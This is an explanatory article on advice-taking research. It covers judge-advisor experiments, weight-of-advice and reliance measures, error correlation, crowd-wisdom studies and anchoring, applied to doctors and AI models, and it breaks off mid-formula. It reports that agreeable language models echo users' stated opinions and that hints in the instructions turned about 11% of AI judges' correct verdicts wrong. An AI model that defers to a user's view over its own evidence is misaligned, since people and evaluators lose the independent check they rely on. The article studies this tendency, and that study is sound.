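# How AI advisors and human decision makers distort each other's independent judgment

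## How advice experiments work and how influence is measured

Advice taking is a small field within the psychology of judgment. It studies how people use someone else's opinion when the decision remains theirs: how far they move towards it, when they ignore it, and whether they end up more accurate. For most of the field's history, the advice came from another person. Researchers now run the same experiments on people who work with AI models, both those that sort cases into categories and the language models behind chatbots.

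Suppose a doctor and a model both conclude that a patient has pneumonia. If the doctor examined the patient and the model processed the chart, each without the other's answer, their agreement should be some evidence that the diagnosis is right. But the doctor may have read the model's answer first and then found pneumonia in an ambiguous X-ray. Or the doctor may have typed "probably pneumonia" into the prompt, and the model may have repeated that suspicion in more polished wording. The patient's file would show the same two matching opinions in each case, so nobody could tell from it who copied whom, if anyone did.

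To find out, someone has to record the opinions before they meet.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists study the influence of advice with judge-advisor experiments. The judge makes the final decision, and the advisor only gives an opinion. Usually the judge answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer to the same question, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), for example, students estimated the distance by air between European capitals, saw an earlier participant's estimate, and then estimated again. Because the experimenters know the true distance, they can also check whether the second estimate was more accurate.

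Advice experiments are deliberately simple. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies and describes a typical laboratory setting in which the judge and advisor are strangers with no past or future together, the decision takes minutes, and the judge gets the advice whether or not he or she wants it. Few people in a hospital or a company take advice this way, but the simple setting means that very little besides the advice comes between the judge's first and final answers.

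Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor arrangement in 1995, in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they did so because existing research didn't fit the ordinary situation in which several people contribute and one decides. Research on groups dealt with equals who reach a joint verdict, and research on individual decisions left other people out. Their study compared three kinds of judge: those who made up their minds before receiving advice, those who saw the advice first, and those who had only the advice to go on. *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) reports that judges relied more on advisors who were highly confident. Judges who depended almost wholly on the advice could also become overconfident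 in their decisions.

If a judge answers both before and after seeing the advice, the experimenter can measure how far the judge's answer moved. If the judge sees the advice first, there is only one answer, so the experimenter needs a second group for comparison. Koehler and Beauregard ran that comparison in 2006 by having students guess the years of 100 historical events, such as the founding of the Hudson's Bay Company. Students' guesses were a median of 50 years away from another student's guess when they answered before seeing it, and 10 years away when they saw it first.

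Judges have to record their first answer before they see the advice, because they cannot reconstruct it later. Koehler and Beauregard tested this in their third experiment by asking students who had already seen the advisor's guess to give the guess they would have made without it. Their answers lay a median of 20 years from the advisor's, compared with 55 for students who had not seen it. In the first experiment, students who saw the advice early also rated it as more trustworthy. They gave a 53.1% chance that the true year fell within a fixed range around the advisor's guess, compared with 48.1% for students who had answered first, although both groups had the same information by then.

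Judges who are given only the advice have no opinion of their own for it to change. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel later used a similar condition, with questions about the calories in food. Some participants could form an estimate before they received other people's estimates, and some could not. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel suspected that people's own opinions are a main obstacle to making good use of the opinions of others.

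A blind judgment, meaning one made without having seen the other party's answer, can still be influenced by advice on earlier questions. Across three experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that such advice improved judges' first answers to later questions, particularly when the advice was good. For example, someone who has just received a decent estimate of the distance from London to Rome can better estimate the distance from Paris to Madrid. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, encountered the same issue with a model as advisor. Their 46 participants judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Partway through the project, the researchers noticed that repeated contact with the model could shift the diagnoses people made before seeing its advice, so they added each case's position in the sequence to their analysis.

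### Weight of advice

For numerical answers the standard measure is the weight of advice. It expresses the judge's movement as a share of the distance between the first answer and the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge first answers 100, sees advice of 140, and settles on 112. The judge has moved 12 of the 40 units between the first answer and the advice, so the advice has a weight of 12/40, or 0.3, and the first answer has the remaining 0.7. A weight of 0 means the judge kept the first answer, 0.5 means the judge moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted the advice. Because the weight is a proportion, researchers can compare results from questions with different units, such as calories and kilometres.

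This measure breaks down when the judge and advisor already agree. If the judge's first estimate and the advice are both 100, the denominator is zero and the weight can't be computed, so researchers drop the trial. The data therefore exclude cases of agreement like the pneumonia example. The measure also works poorly when the two nearly agree. If the advice is 101 and the judge's final answer is 105, the weight is 5, which doesn't sensibly describe anything the judge did.

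Judges' final answers also sometimes fall outside the range between their first answer and the advice. If a judge starts at 100 and is advised 140, a final answer of 150 gives a weight of 1.25, and a final answer of 90 gives −0.25. Researchers commonly set weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0. This usually changes only a few percent of trials, but it makes a judge who moved away from the advice look like one who ignored it. It also biases the average slightly towards finding influence, because no trial can count as negative.

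An average weight can also hide how individual judges responded. If ten judges have a mean weight of 0.3, each may have moved about 30% of the way toward the advice, or seven may have kept their estimate of 100 while three switched to 140. The second pattern is plausible because Soll and Larrick, whose work Koehler and Beauregard discuss, suggest that people more often try to pick the better of two answers than to average them. The weight also doesn't measure whether the advice's influence was a mistake, since it is 0.3 whether the right answer was 140 or 90.

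### Yes-or-no decisions

A doctor who receives advice on a diagnosis can keep the first decision or switch, but can't move partway toward the advice. For tasks of this kind, Treffenstädt writes, researchers have usually counted how often the final decision matched the advice. This measure is flawed because it includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision without the advice.

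In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a finer scheme, which von Felten and colleagues adopt. It uses only cases where the judge's first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| First decision | AI advice | What the judge does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Overreliance |
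| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first decision | Incorrect self-reliance, or underreliance |

Overreliance here means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is a state of mind. A user may trust a system very little and still follow it to save time.

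Two ratios summarise the table, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the judge ended up right, out of those where the judge started out wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the judge kept the right answer, out of those where the judge started out right and the advice was wrong. A judge who always ended up right would score 1 on both.

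Reliance needs two measures because people who switch to the model's answer equally often can differ in how well they use its advice. In an invented example, a doctor decides whether each of 200 scans shows a tumour and disagrees with the model on 50. The model is right on 30 of those and the doctor on 20. The doctor switches on 18 of the 30 and 5 of the 20, which gives a relative AI reliance of 0.6 (18/30) and a relative self-reliance of 0.75 (15/20). A colleague with the same scans and first readings also switches 23 times, but on 8 of the 30 and 15 of the 20, which gives scores of 0.27 and 0.25. The first doctor ends up right on 33 of the disputed scans and the colleague on 13.

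The analysis excludes the other 150 scans, where the doctor and model agreed from the start, because they contain no information about reliance. If the doctor's first diagnosis and the model's output are both "tumour", a doctor who always follows the model and one who ignores it will both give "tumour" as their final diagnosis. Agreement might well have made the doctor more confident, but the final decision doesn't show this.

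In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw the model's recommendation only when it contradicted their first choice. The researchers left out matching advice because nobody in a trial run with ten students had changed a decision after receiving it. This saved a step, but it also changed the situation slightly. Participants learned that advice meant disagreement, so getting no advice became a kind of confirmation.

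*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Twenty of them used the sequence of answer, advice and revised answer, at least in part, but only ten applied the scoring scheme above. Ten others used an older scheme that compares the advice with the final decision and ignores the judge's first answer. Under the older scheme, a doctor who was wrong from the start, received the same wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as overreliant, though the advice may have had no effect. A doctor who was right from the start is credited with appropriate reliance if the model simply agreed. When two studies report different rates of overreliance, the difference may therefore come from how they scored decisions.

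When there are more than two possible answers, the four outcomes don't cover cases where the participant and the model give different wrong answers. For example, the patient might have a cold when the participant's answer is influenza and the model's is dengue. A participant who then switches to dengue has plainly followed the model, but the case fits none of the four rows.

### Why people give advice too little weight

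Judges usually move too little toward advice from other people, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. Across 129 samples with about 17,000 participants, the average weight of advice is 0.39, and there are signs that studies with lower weights went unpublished, so the true figure may be smaller. If the advisor is about as accurate as the judge and their errors are independent, a weight of 0.5, which averages the two estimates, gives a smaller error on average.

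Treffenstädt lists experiments in which the effect appeared for novice and expert judges, for novice and expert advice (though to different degrees), after feedback on performance, and even when the advice was a statistical forecast better than the judge's own. Judges do give better advice more weight, but much also depends on what the experimenter tells them about the advisor. The average weight is 0.48 for advisors described as good, 0.37 for those described neutrally, and 0.32 for those described as poor. Judges may also heavily discount advice that is far from their own view, according to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an experiment on second opinions in AI-assisted decisions. Yaniv (2012) reports that people who see two, four or eight other opinions give the whole set roughly the same weight.

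There are three main explanations for why judges discount advice. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute it to unequal access to reasons. A judge who estimates 100 knows the reasons for that estimate, but not the reasons for an advisor's estimate of 140. On this account, discounting is close to reasonable, because the judge weights each opinion by the evidence he or she can see for it. The second explanation is that people believe their own judgment is better than other people's. The third is anchoring, in which a value seen earlier influences people more than its evidence justifies. Here the judge's own first answer would be the anchor, and the judge would adjust too little away from it. Treffenstädt notes that studies able to compare the explanations have found more support for the first two than for anchoring.

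According to the access-to-reasons account, people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons behind it. If this is right, they should discount a language model's advice less, because the model supplies fluent reasons of any length along with its answer. This should happen even if those reasons are bad.

Politeness may also affect how much weight judges give to advice. Harvey and Fischer suggested that judges give token weight to any advice so as not to discourage the advisor from helping again. People presumably don't worry about discouraging software, but they do say "please" to chatbots, so some of this politeness may extend to AI advisors.

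### A model as advisor, a model as judge

These methods all measure influence on the judge, not on the advisor. Among the studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, 93.0% took the decision maker's perspective and only 14.7% took the advisor's (some took both). In many of the experiments, the advice was a list of numbers from an earlier session, so the advisor could not react to the judge.

A classifier that reads a scan fits that setup because it computes its answer from the image, without the doctor's opinion. A language model often doesn't, because the person consulting it writes the prompt and may well include their own view, which gives the advisor the judge's opinion before it offers any advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overly agreeable models can reinforce what users already believe. To the user, this looks just like a second opinion in their favour.

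A model can also be the judge, with a person's remark as the advice. People now use models to grade answers and check other systems' work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested four models in this role on five datasets. The researchers recorded each model's verdict without a hint, then added a hint to its instructions that pointed to the opposite verdict. Even a deliberately weak, hedged hint turned 11% of the initially correct verdicts wrong, averaged over the combinations of model and dataset. The rate ranged from 7% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to 14% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In the terms of the table above, this is overreliance, and the 11% average corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 0.89.

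Measuring influence is in one respect easier with a model than with a person. A person who has seen the advice cannot unsee it, as the students with their historical dates showed, whereas a researcher can put the same question to a fresh copy of the model with the hint and without it. (A model may answer differently on two identical runs, so the researcher also needs to know how often that happens.)

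Measuring how the doctor and the model influence each other requires a blind answer from each, given without knowing the other's opinion. The model's influence on the doctor is the difference between the doctor's diagnoses before and after seeing the model's output. The doctor's influence on the model is the difference between the model's answers to prompts with and without the doctor's suspicion.

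## What independence means and why it makes a second opinion worth having

Comparing blind answers shows who influenced whom, but people who ask for a second opinion usually also want to find out if they are wrong. A second opinion can help with that only if it tends to differ from the first when the first is wrong. People usually call this independence, but the word covers three different conditions, and two opinions can meet one without meeting the others.

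### Blindness, uncorrelated errors and separate evidence

Two parties are blind to each other if neither has seen the other's answers. Their errors are uncorrelated if knowing how far off one of them is gives no clue to how far off the other is. They have separate evidence if they rely on different data, methods or training. Whoever arranges the exchange can keep the parties blind, but no one can directly make their errors uncorrelated, and a researcher needs many cases with known answers to check whether they are.

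Suppose two radiologists read the same chest X-ray in separate rooms. The patient moved during the exposure, so part of a rib looks like a small tumour. Both radiologists trained in the same department, which taught them to report such shadows, so both report a tumour. They make the same mistake even though neither influenced the other. A model trained on that department's labelled scans might well make it too.

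Separate evidence would have helped here, but it doesn't guarantee independence either. If a nurse puts the wrong name on a blood sample, two laboratories can run different tests on it and both will report results for the wrong patient. Someone can also judge independently while knowing the first opinion. A pathologist who knows that the radiologists reported a tumour can still examine the tissue under a microscope and find none, although that knowledge may sway the reading of an ambiguous slide.

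*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, mathematically models judges who don't communicate with each other. Each judge sees the same cues, such as medical tests or past sales, and forms an opinion from a weighted average of them plus random noise. The opinions correlate more strongly when the cues correlate, when the judges weight them alike, and when there are more cues. Without noise, two judges who use the same weights give identical answers. If one relies only on a blood test and the other only on a scan, their opinions still correlate as strongly as the two tests do. Noise lowers the correlation, but only by making the judges less reliable, so frequent disagreement between two advisors is not in itself a reason to value them.

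Real experts' judgments correlate strongly. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast its yearly page sales. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

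These are correlations between opinions, however, and competent judges agree partly because they are both close to the truth. If two judges' estimates each correlate at 0.6 with the true values and their errors are unrelated, their estimates will correlate at 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) with each other. A correlation of 0.8 between the same two judges would mean that they share errors as well as knowledge.

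### What a second estimate adds to an average

The value of uncorrelated errors is easiest to calculate for numerical estimates. Suppose two parties estimate the same distance. Each is right on average, but individual estimates miss by a typical amount, the standard deviation σ. The error of their average is half the sum of the two errors, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

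variance of the average = ¼(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

where ρ is the error correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If σ is 10 km and ρ is 0, the variance is 50 and the average has a standard deviation of 7.1 km. The estimates improve each other because one party is often too high when the other is too low, so part of the error cancels. At ρ = 0.6 this happens less often, and the standard deviation is 8.9 km. At ρ = 1 the two parties always make the same error, and the average is no better than either estimate alone.

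The calculation assumes that neither party consistently errs in one direction. If both tend to underestimate distances by 20 km, the average of their estimates will also tend to be 20 km too low, no matter how the rest of their errors correlate.

Adding more parties helps less than one might expect. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If n equally good opinions all have the same error correlation ρ with each other, then

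effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.6, two opinions are worth 1.25 independent ones, and ten are worth 1.56. This equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 1.67 here, so even a hundred such opinions are worth less than two independent ones. The same would hold for a panel of language models if their errors were equally correlated.

In 1978 Hogarth published a related formula for choosing experts. It uses the correlation between opinions. If r is the average correlation of each expert's estimates with the truth, and c is the average correlation between the experts, then

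correlation of the group's average with the truth = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

Suppose a judge and two potential partners all make estimates that correlate at 0.6 with the truth. If the judge's estimates correlate at 0.8 with the first partner's, the average of the two correlates at 0.63 with the truth. That rises to 0.72 with the second partner, whose estimates correlate at only 0.4 with the judge's. Hogarth concluded that adding an expert who thinks differently from the group can be better than adding the one with the best individual record. According to Broomell and Budescu, a later test confirmed the formula's main predictions even where some of its assumptions failed.

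### When one party is more accurate

A judge and an advisor are rarely equally good. If their errors are uncorrelated, the judge should give more weight to the estimate with the lower error variance. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, give the example of a judge whose error variance is three times the advisor's, who should give the advice 75% of the weight. If the judge's error variance is instead a third of the advisor's, the advice should get 25%. Even a poor advisor deserves some weight, as long as their errors are independent of the judge's and have finite variance.

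In practice, judges have to guess how good the advisor is. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that if the difference in skill is small or hard to see, a plain average is safer than trying to weight the estimates by skill. But when the judge's typical error is 50% larger than the advisor's, weighting does better than averaging even if the judge misjudges the difference by half.

Correlated errors change this. *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the method for finding the best weights to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who chose the weights that make the variance of the combined error as small as possible. If the better estimate has a standard deviation of σ1 and the weaker one σ2, the best weight for the weaker estimate is

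weight = (σ1² − ρσ1σ2) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

This is zero when ρ = σ1/σ2. At that point the weaker opinion adds nothing to the better one, even though it would be useful if the two opinions' errors were uncorrelated. With standard deviations of 10 and 15, the results are as follows.

| Error correlation | Best weight for the weaker estimate | Standard deviation with the best weights | Standard deviation of a plain average |
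|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 9.8 | 11.9 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a plain average is already slightly worse than the better estimate alone. When a judge and a weaker advisor have similar blind spots, the judge would be more accurate keeping their own estimate than averaging it with the advisor's.

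The weight in the last row is negative because the weaker estimate exaggerates the error it shares with the better one. At a correlation of 0.8, when the better estimate is 10 too high, the weaker one is on average 12 too high. The truth therefore probably lies on the other side of the better estimate, and the best combination moves away from the weaker one. This works only if the correlation is known precisely. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), which concerns physical measurements, warns that with negative weights a wrong value for the correlation can make the result look more certain than it is. Forecasters can rule out negative weights, which according to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) has the same effect as shrinking the estimated covariances between the forecasts. A doctor with one AI advisor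 is unlikely to know the correlation to within a tenth, so it would be reckless to move away from the AI's advice on these grounds.

Accuracy can also matter more than independence. Suppose a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 can consult one of two advisors. The first advisor's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and are uncorrelated with the judge's. The second advisor's errors have a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's. The best combination of the judge's estimate and the first advisor's has a standard deviation of 8.9, while adopting the second advisor's estimate outright gives 5.

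### An advisor who has seen the judge's answer

The judge's and advisor's errors can be correlated because they share evidence or training, or because the advisor sees the judge's answer before giving advice. Suppose they first form separate estimates whose errors are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10. The judge's estimate is 100 and the advisor's is 140. After seeing the judge's estimate, the advisor reports the midpoint, 120.

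This contaminated report is more accurate than the advisor's own estimate because it averages two independent estimates, which gives it a standard deviation of 7.1. But the judge mistakes it for a separate opinion, averages it with 100, and settles on 110. That answer gives the judge's own estimate three quarters of the weight and the advisor's one quarter, so its variance is 100 × (9/16 + 1/16) = 62.5 and its standard deviation is 7.9. A blind advisor would have reported 140, and the judge would have settled on 120, with a standard deviation of 7.1.

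The contaminated advisor is therefore more accurate alone but less useful to the judge. A hospital that tested both versions by comparing their reports with the truth would find a typical error of 7.1 for the contaminated advisor and 10 for the blind one, and would probably buy the less useful one.

If the advisor moves a fraction k of the way towards the judge's estimate, and the judge then averages the two estimates, the variance of the final answer is σ²(1 + k²)/2. This is the earlier formula for the average with k² in place of ρ, so moving halfway increases the variance as much as an error correlation of 0.25. Small moves have little effect. Moving a quarter of the way raises the standard deviation from 7.1 to only 7.3, but moving four fifths of the way raises it to 9.1.

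Contamination does more harm when the judge discounts advice, because the advisor has already moved towards the judge and the judge then discounts the difference that remains. Experiments with human advisors found an average weight of advice of 0.39. At that weight, the judge's final estimate would have a standard deviation of 7.2 after hearing the blind advisor and 8.3 after hearing the contaminated one.

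A judge who knows that the advisor moved exactly halfway can work out the advisor's own estimate. If the judge answered 100 and the advisor reported 120, that estimate was 140. The average of 100 and 140 is 120, so the judge should adopt the report as it stands. The formula for the best weights gives the same result. The report has a standard deviation of 7.1 against the judge's 10, a ratio of 0.71. Because this ratio equals the correlation between the report's error and that of the judge's first answer, the judge should give the first answer no further weight. In a judge-advisor experiment, this judge would have a weight of advice of 1 and might look gullible.

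The loss comes from not knowing how far the advisor moved toward the judge's answer. If the judge assumes that the advisor moved halfway when the advisor had not seen the judge's answer, the judge will adopt an estimate with a standard deviation of 10 and gain nothing from the exchange. Few advisors state how far they moved, and the distance may vary from one question to the next. When the advisor does move halfway, the judge sees a gap of 20 between the two answers instead of the original 40, and may become more confident because of it.

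### Agreement on yes-or-no questions

Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged, so the judge has to rely on whether they agree. Suppose a human and a model each classify scans as showing a tumour or not, each is right on 80% of scans, and their errors are uncorrelated. Both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68%, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (64/68).

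Now suppose the model copies the human's answer on a random half of the scans and judges the other half independently. The table shows the results for 1,000 scans.

| | Blind model | Model that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only the human right | 160 | 80 |
| Only the model right | 160 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 94% | 86% |
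| Share of the human's errors exposed by disagreement | 80% | 40% |

The model is right on 800 scans in both columns, so a test of its accuracy wouldn't reveal the copying. The copying model also agrees with the human more often, on 840 scans instead of 680, which a hospital might take as a sign that the system works well. But it disagrees with only 80 of the human's 200 errors, compared with 160 for the blind model.

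The right-hand column would look the same if the model never copied the human but their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Someone who sees only the two sets of answers and the truth can't tell the two cases apart. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because hiding the human's answer from the model would stop the copying but would do nothing about difficulties the two share.

Copying does even more damage when there are more possible answers. Suppose there are five possible diagnoses and errors are spread evenly over the four wrong ones. Two parties who can't see each other's answers rarely make the same mistake, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If one party is a model that copies the other half the time, that figure falls to 87%, because a copied mistake always matches the original, however many wrong answers are possible.

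Some decision rules depend on agreement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies one called the hybrid confirmation tree. A human and an AI system judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, the organisation accepts their answer, and if they disagree, a second human decides. The paper's formula for the rule's accuracy assumes that all the judgments are independent. If all three parties are 80% accurate, the rule is right 89.6% of the time. If the AI system copied the first human half the time, the rule would be right only 84.8% of the time. It would also look more efficient, because the second human would have to settle 160 cases in every 1,000 instead of 320.

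### Do groups do better when their members stay independent?

These calculations might suggest that people should never see each other's answers before someone combines them. Researchers have tested this idea on groups in studies of "the wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many guesses is often more accurate than most of the guesses.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues argued that even mild social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates. When students saw the others' answers, their estimates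 moved closer together, but the collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident.

An equation that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to show what this result means. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − diversity

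where diversity is the variance of the estimates around their own average. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, with a squared error of 25. The individual squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650, and the diversity is 625. After talking, they guess 103 and 107. The average is still 105 and its squared error is still 25, but the members' average squared error has fallen to 29 and the diversity to 4.

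Both people in this example have become much more accurate, although their average hasn't improved. Whenever a group loses diversity while its collective error stays the same, its members must become more accurate on average. Becker (2018) points this out in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* and cites a reanalysis by Farrell, who confirmed that individual errors fell in the Zurich data. The diversity that the two people lost is useful mainly to an outsider. Someone who heard 80 and 130 would know that the answer was uncertain and would have a range that contained the truth, while someone who heard 103 and 107 would have neither advantage.

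Becker, Brackbill and Centola also reported an experiment in 2017 in which influence made the group's average itself more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked in networks of 40 in which everyone had the same number of connections. These participants first made an estimate on their own, then saw their neighbours' average estimate and revised their own twice. Across 13 such networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, the average individual error by 23%, and the error of the group's average by 10%. In control groups, where people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's, the group's average did not improve significantly.

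The groups seem to have improved because people who were more accurate at the start revised their estimates less, which gave them more influence on the group's final estimate. This pattern held even after the researchers allowed for how far each person had been from the neighbours' average. If the amount people revised had been unrelated to their accuracy, the standard model of such networks predicts that the group would have settled on the average of its first estimates and been no more accurate than before. Becker's later experiment on financial forecasts had that result, with individuals improving while the group's average stayed about the same. The 10% gain is therefore evidence against the view that influence always harms groups, but it depends on more accurate people revising less. Becker also argues from simulations that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such a gain.

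Whether influence helps a group also depends on how its first estimates are distributed. On hard questions, many people guess too low and a few guess far too high. The Zurich students' average for the population density of Switzerland was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Influence can improve such an average by limiting the effect of the extreme guesses. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that groups were more likely to improve after interacting when their first estimates were lopsided in this way. When the first estimates were closer to a symmetrical bell curve, groups did better if everyone's influence stayed equal.

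This finding fits *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a simulation that reproduced the Zurich results. It concluded that the question of whether influence helps or harms is badly posed, because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, if most members share a bias, interaction gathers the estimates more tightly around the wrong value. The evidence therefore supports collecting blind answers first, since without them nobody can tell which kind of group they have, but it doesn't support a general rule that independence is best. In all four of the reanalysed experiments, people gave a blind estimate before they saw anyone else's, so the gains don't show what happens when people see an answer before forming their own.

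Becker and colleagues also tested networks in which one member, picked at random, had far more connections than anyone else. The groups moved towards this central member's first answer. When that answer pulled them towards the truth, the error of the group's average fell by 43%, and when it pulled them away, the error rose by 19%. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, considers this kind of centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds, although Almaatouq and colleagues find that its effect depends on the first estimates.

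A model that forty doctors consult is in a similar position to that central member. It may well deserve more influence than a member picked at random, because the hospital presumably chose it for its accuracy. But when it is wrong, it can lead all forty doctors toward the same error, and a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion may get that error again.

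## When following advice is a distortion and when it is learning

A sensible judge moves towards good advice. Suppose a teacher thinks a student has a 60% chance of passing a course. A model that is right about 85% of students, whether they pass or fail, predicts that this one will fail. If the model's errors are unrelated to the teacher's, the teacher can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds of a pass (60 to 40) by 15/85, which lowers the probability of a pass to 21%. The teacher should now expect a fail, and so should any teacher who was less than 85% sure of a pass. If the model were right about only 60% of students, the same calculation would give a 50% chance of a pass.

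The switch alone therefore doesn't show that the model distorted the teacher's judgment. The teacher may have updated rationally, as above, or may have deferred to a tool with a better record without weighing this student's case. An explanation attached to the prediction may have persuaded the teacher to read the student's file differently. The teacher may also have shown automation bias, which means giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves relative to one's own information. Or the prediction may have acted as an anchor and pulled the teacher towards it regardless of its value as evidence.

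These processes should respond differently to changes in the advice. A teacher who updates rationally changes their judgment less when the model is less accurate, and not at all when its predictions are random. A teacher who defers will follow the model even when the file contains strong evidence that the model never had. Persuasion should weaken if the prediction comes without reasons, though reasons can mislead as well as inform. One contributor to Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* cites work by Julia Minson in which pairs of people combined their opinions very well when they could exchange reasons. But *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which explanations of an AI's decision made people rely on it too much.

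### The argument from order

The usual case for anchoring compares people who see the AI's answer at different times:

- People who see the AI's answer before forming their own end nearer to it than people who answer first.
- Both groups have the same information by the end.
- So the difference between them is anchoring.

People who see advice before making an estimate don't always end nearer to it than people who guess first and then revise. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the final estimates of both groups in five studies and found that those who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it. Koehler and Beauregard's comparison can't test this because one group's guesses came before they had seen the advice.

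In one of these studies, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with a bonus for coming within three years. Half received advice before they saw the photograph. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, the researchers presented the advice as another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group. Those who saw the advice first had less confidence in it and adjusted away from it. In another of the studies, people who saw the advice first were also more likely to find fault with it and look for further cues.

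Bad advice had a different effect. In an experiment with 1,232 people, some were shown another group's highest or lowest guesses, such as 20 or 60 for the age of a 40-year-old man. People who saw these guesses first stayed too close to them. Those who made their own guess first were more accurate overall, although people did better with advice in either order than with none. Seeing advice first can therefore move people closer to a poor answer or further from a good one.

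The two groups also probably don't have the same information. Both have seen the photograph and the advice, but people who guessed first also have an opinion they formed without the advice. If they guessed 41 and the advice is 42, the match is some evidence that both numbers are about right. People who saw 42 first can't make that check, since their own guess may be close to 42 only because they saw it. The same problem arises when researchers vary whether doctors or lawyers see advice before or after making their own judgment.

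Even if both claims were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the people who answered before seeing the advice may be the ones who are wrong. Judges who already hold an opinion usually discount advice, and knowing their own reasons better than the advisor's doesn't seem to fully explain this. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes a study by Soll and Mannes in which judges discounted advice just as much when they no longer had the cues behind their first estimates.

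Suppose people alone would answer 100 on average and the AI answers 140. The human-first group ends at 112 and the AI-first group at 122. Whether either group has moved too far depends on how accurate the AI is. The table uses the weights that Bednarik and Schultze derive for independent errors.

| AI's error variance, compared with the person's | Best final answer | Human-first group, at 112 | AI-first group, at 122 |
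|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as large | 110 | Moved 2 too far | Moved 12 too far |
| Equal | 120 | Moved 8 too little | Moved 2 too far |
| A third as large | 130 | Moved 18 too little | Moved 8 too little |

The gap between the groups is 10 in every row. The AI-first group was closer to the right weight in two of the three rows, but an experiment that reports only the gap can't show which group was closer.

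### Is following a wrong AI anchoring?

Rastogi and colleagues argue that anchoring is a common obstacle to good teamwork between people and AI. They describe a person's decision with an altered version of Bayes' rule:

P(answer | data, AI) ∝ P(data | answer)^α × P(AI prediction | answer)^β × P(answer)^γ

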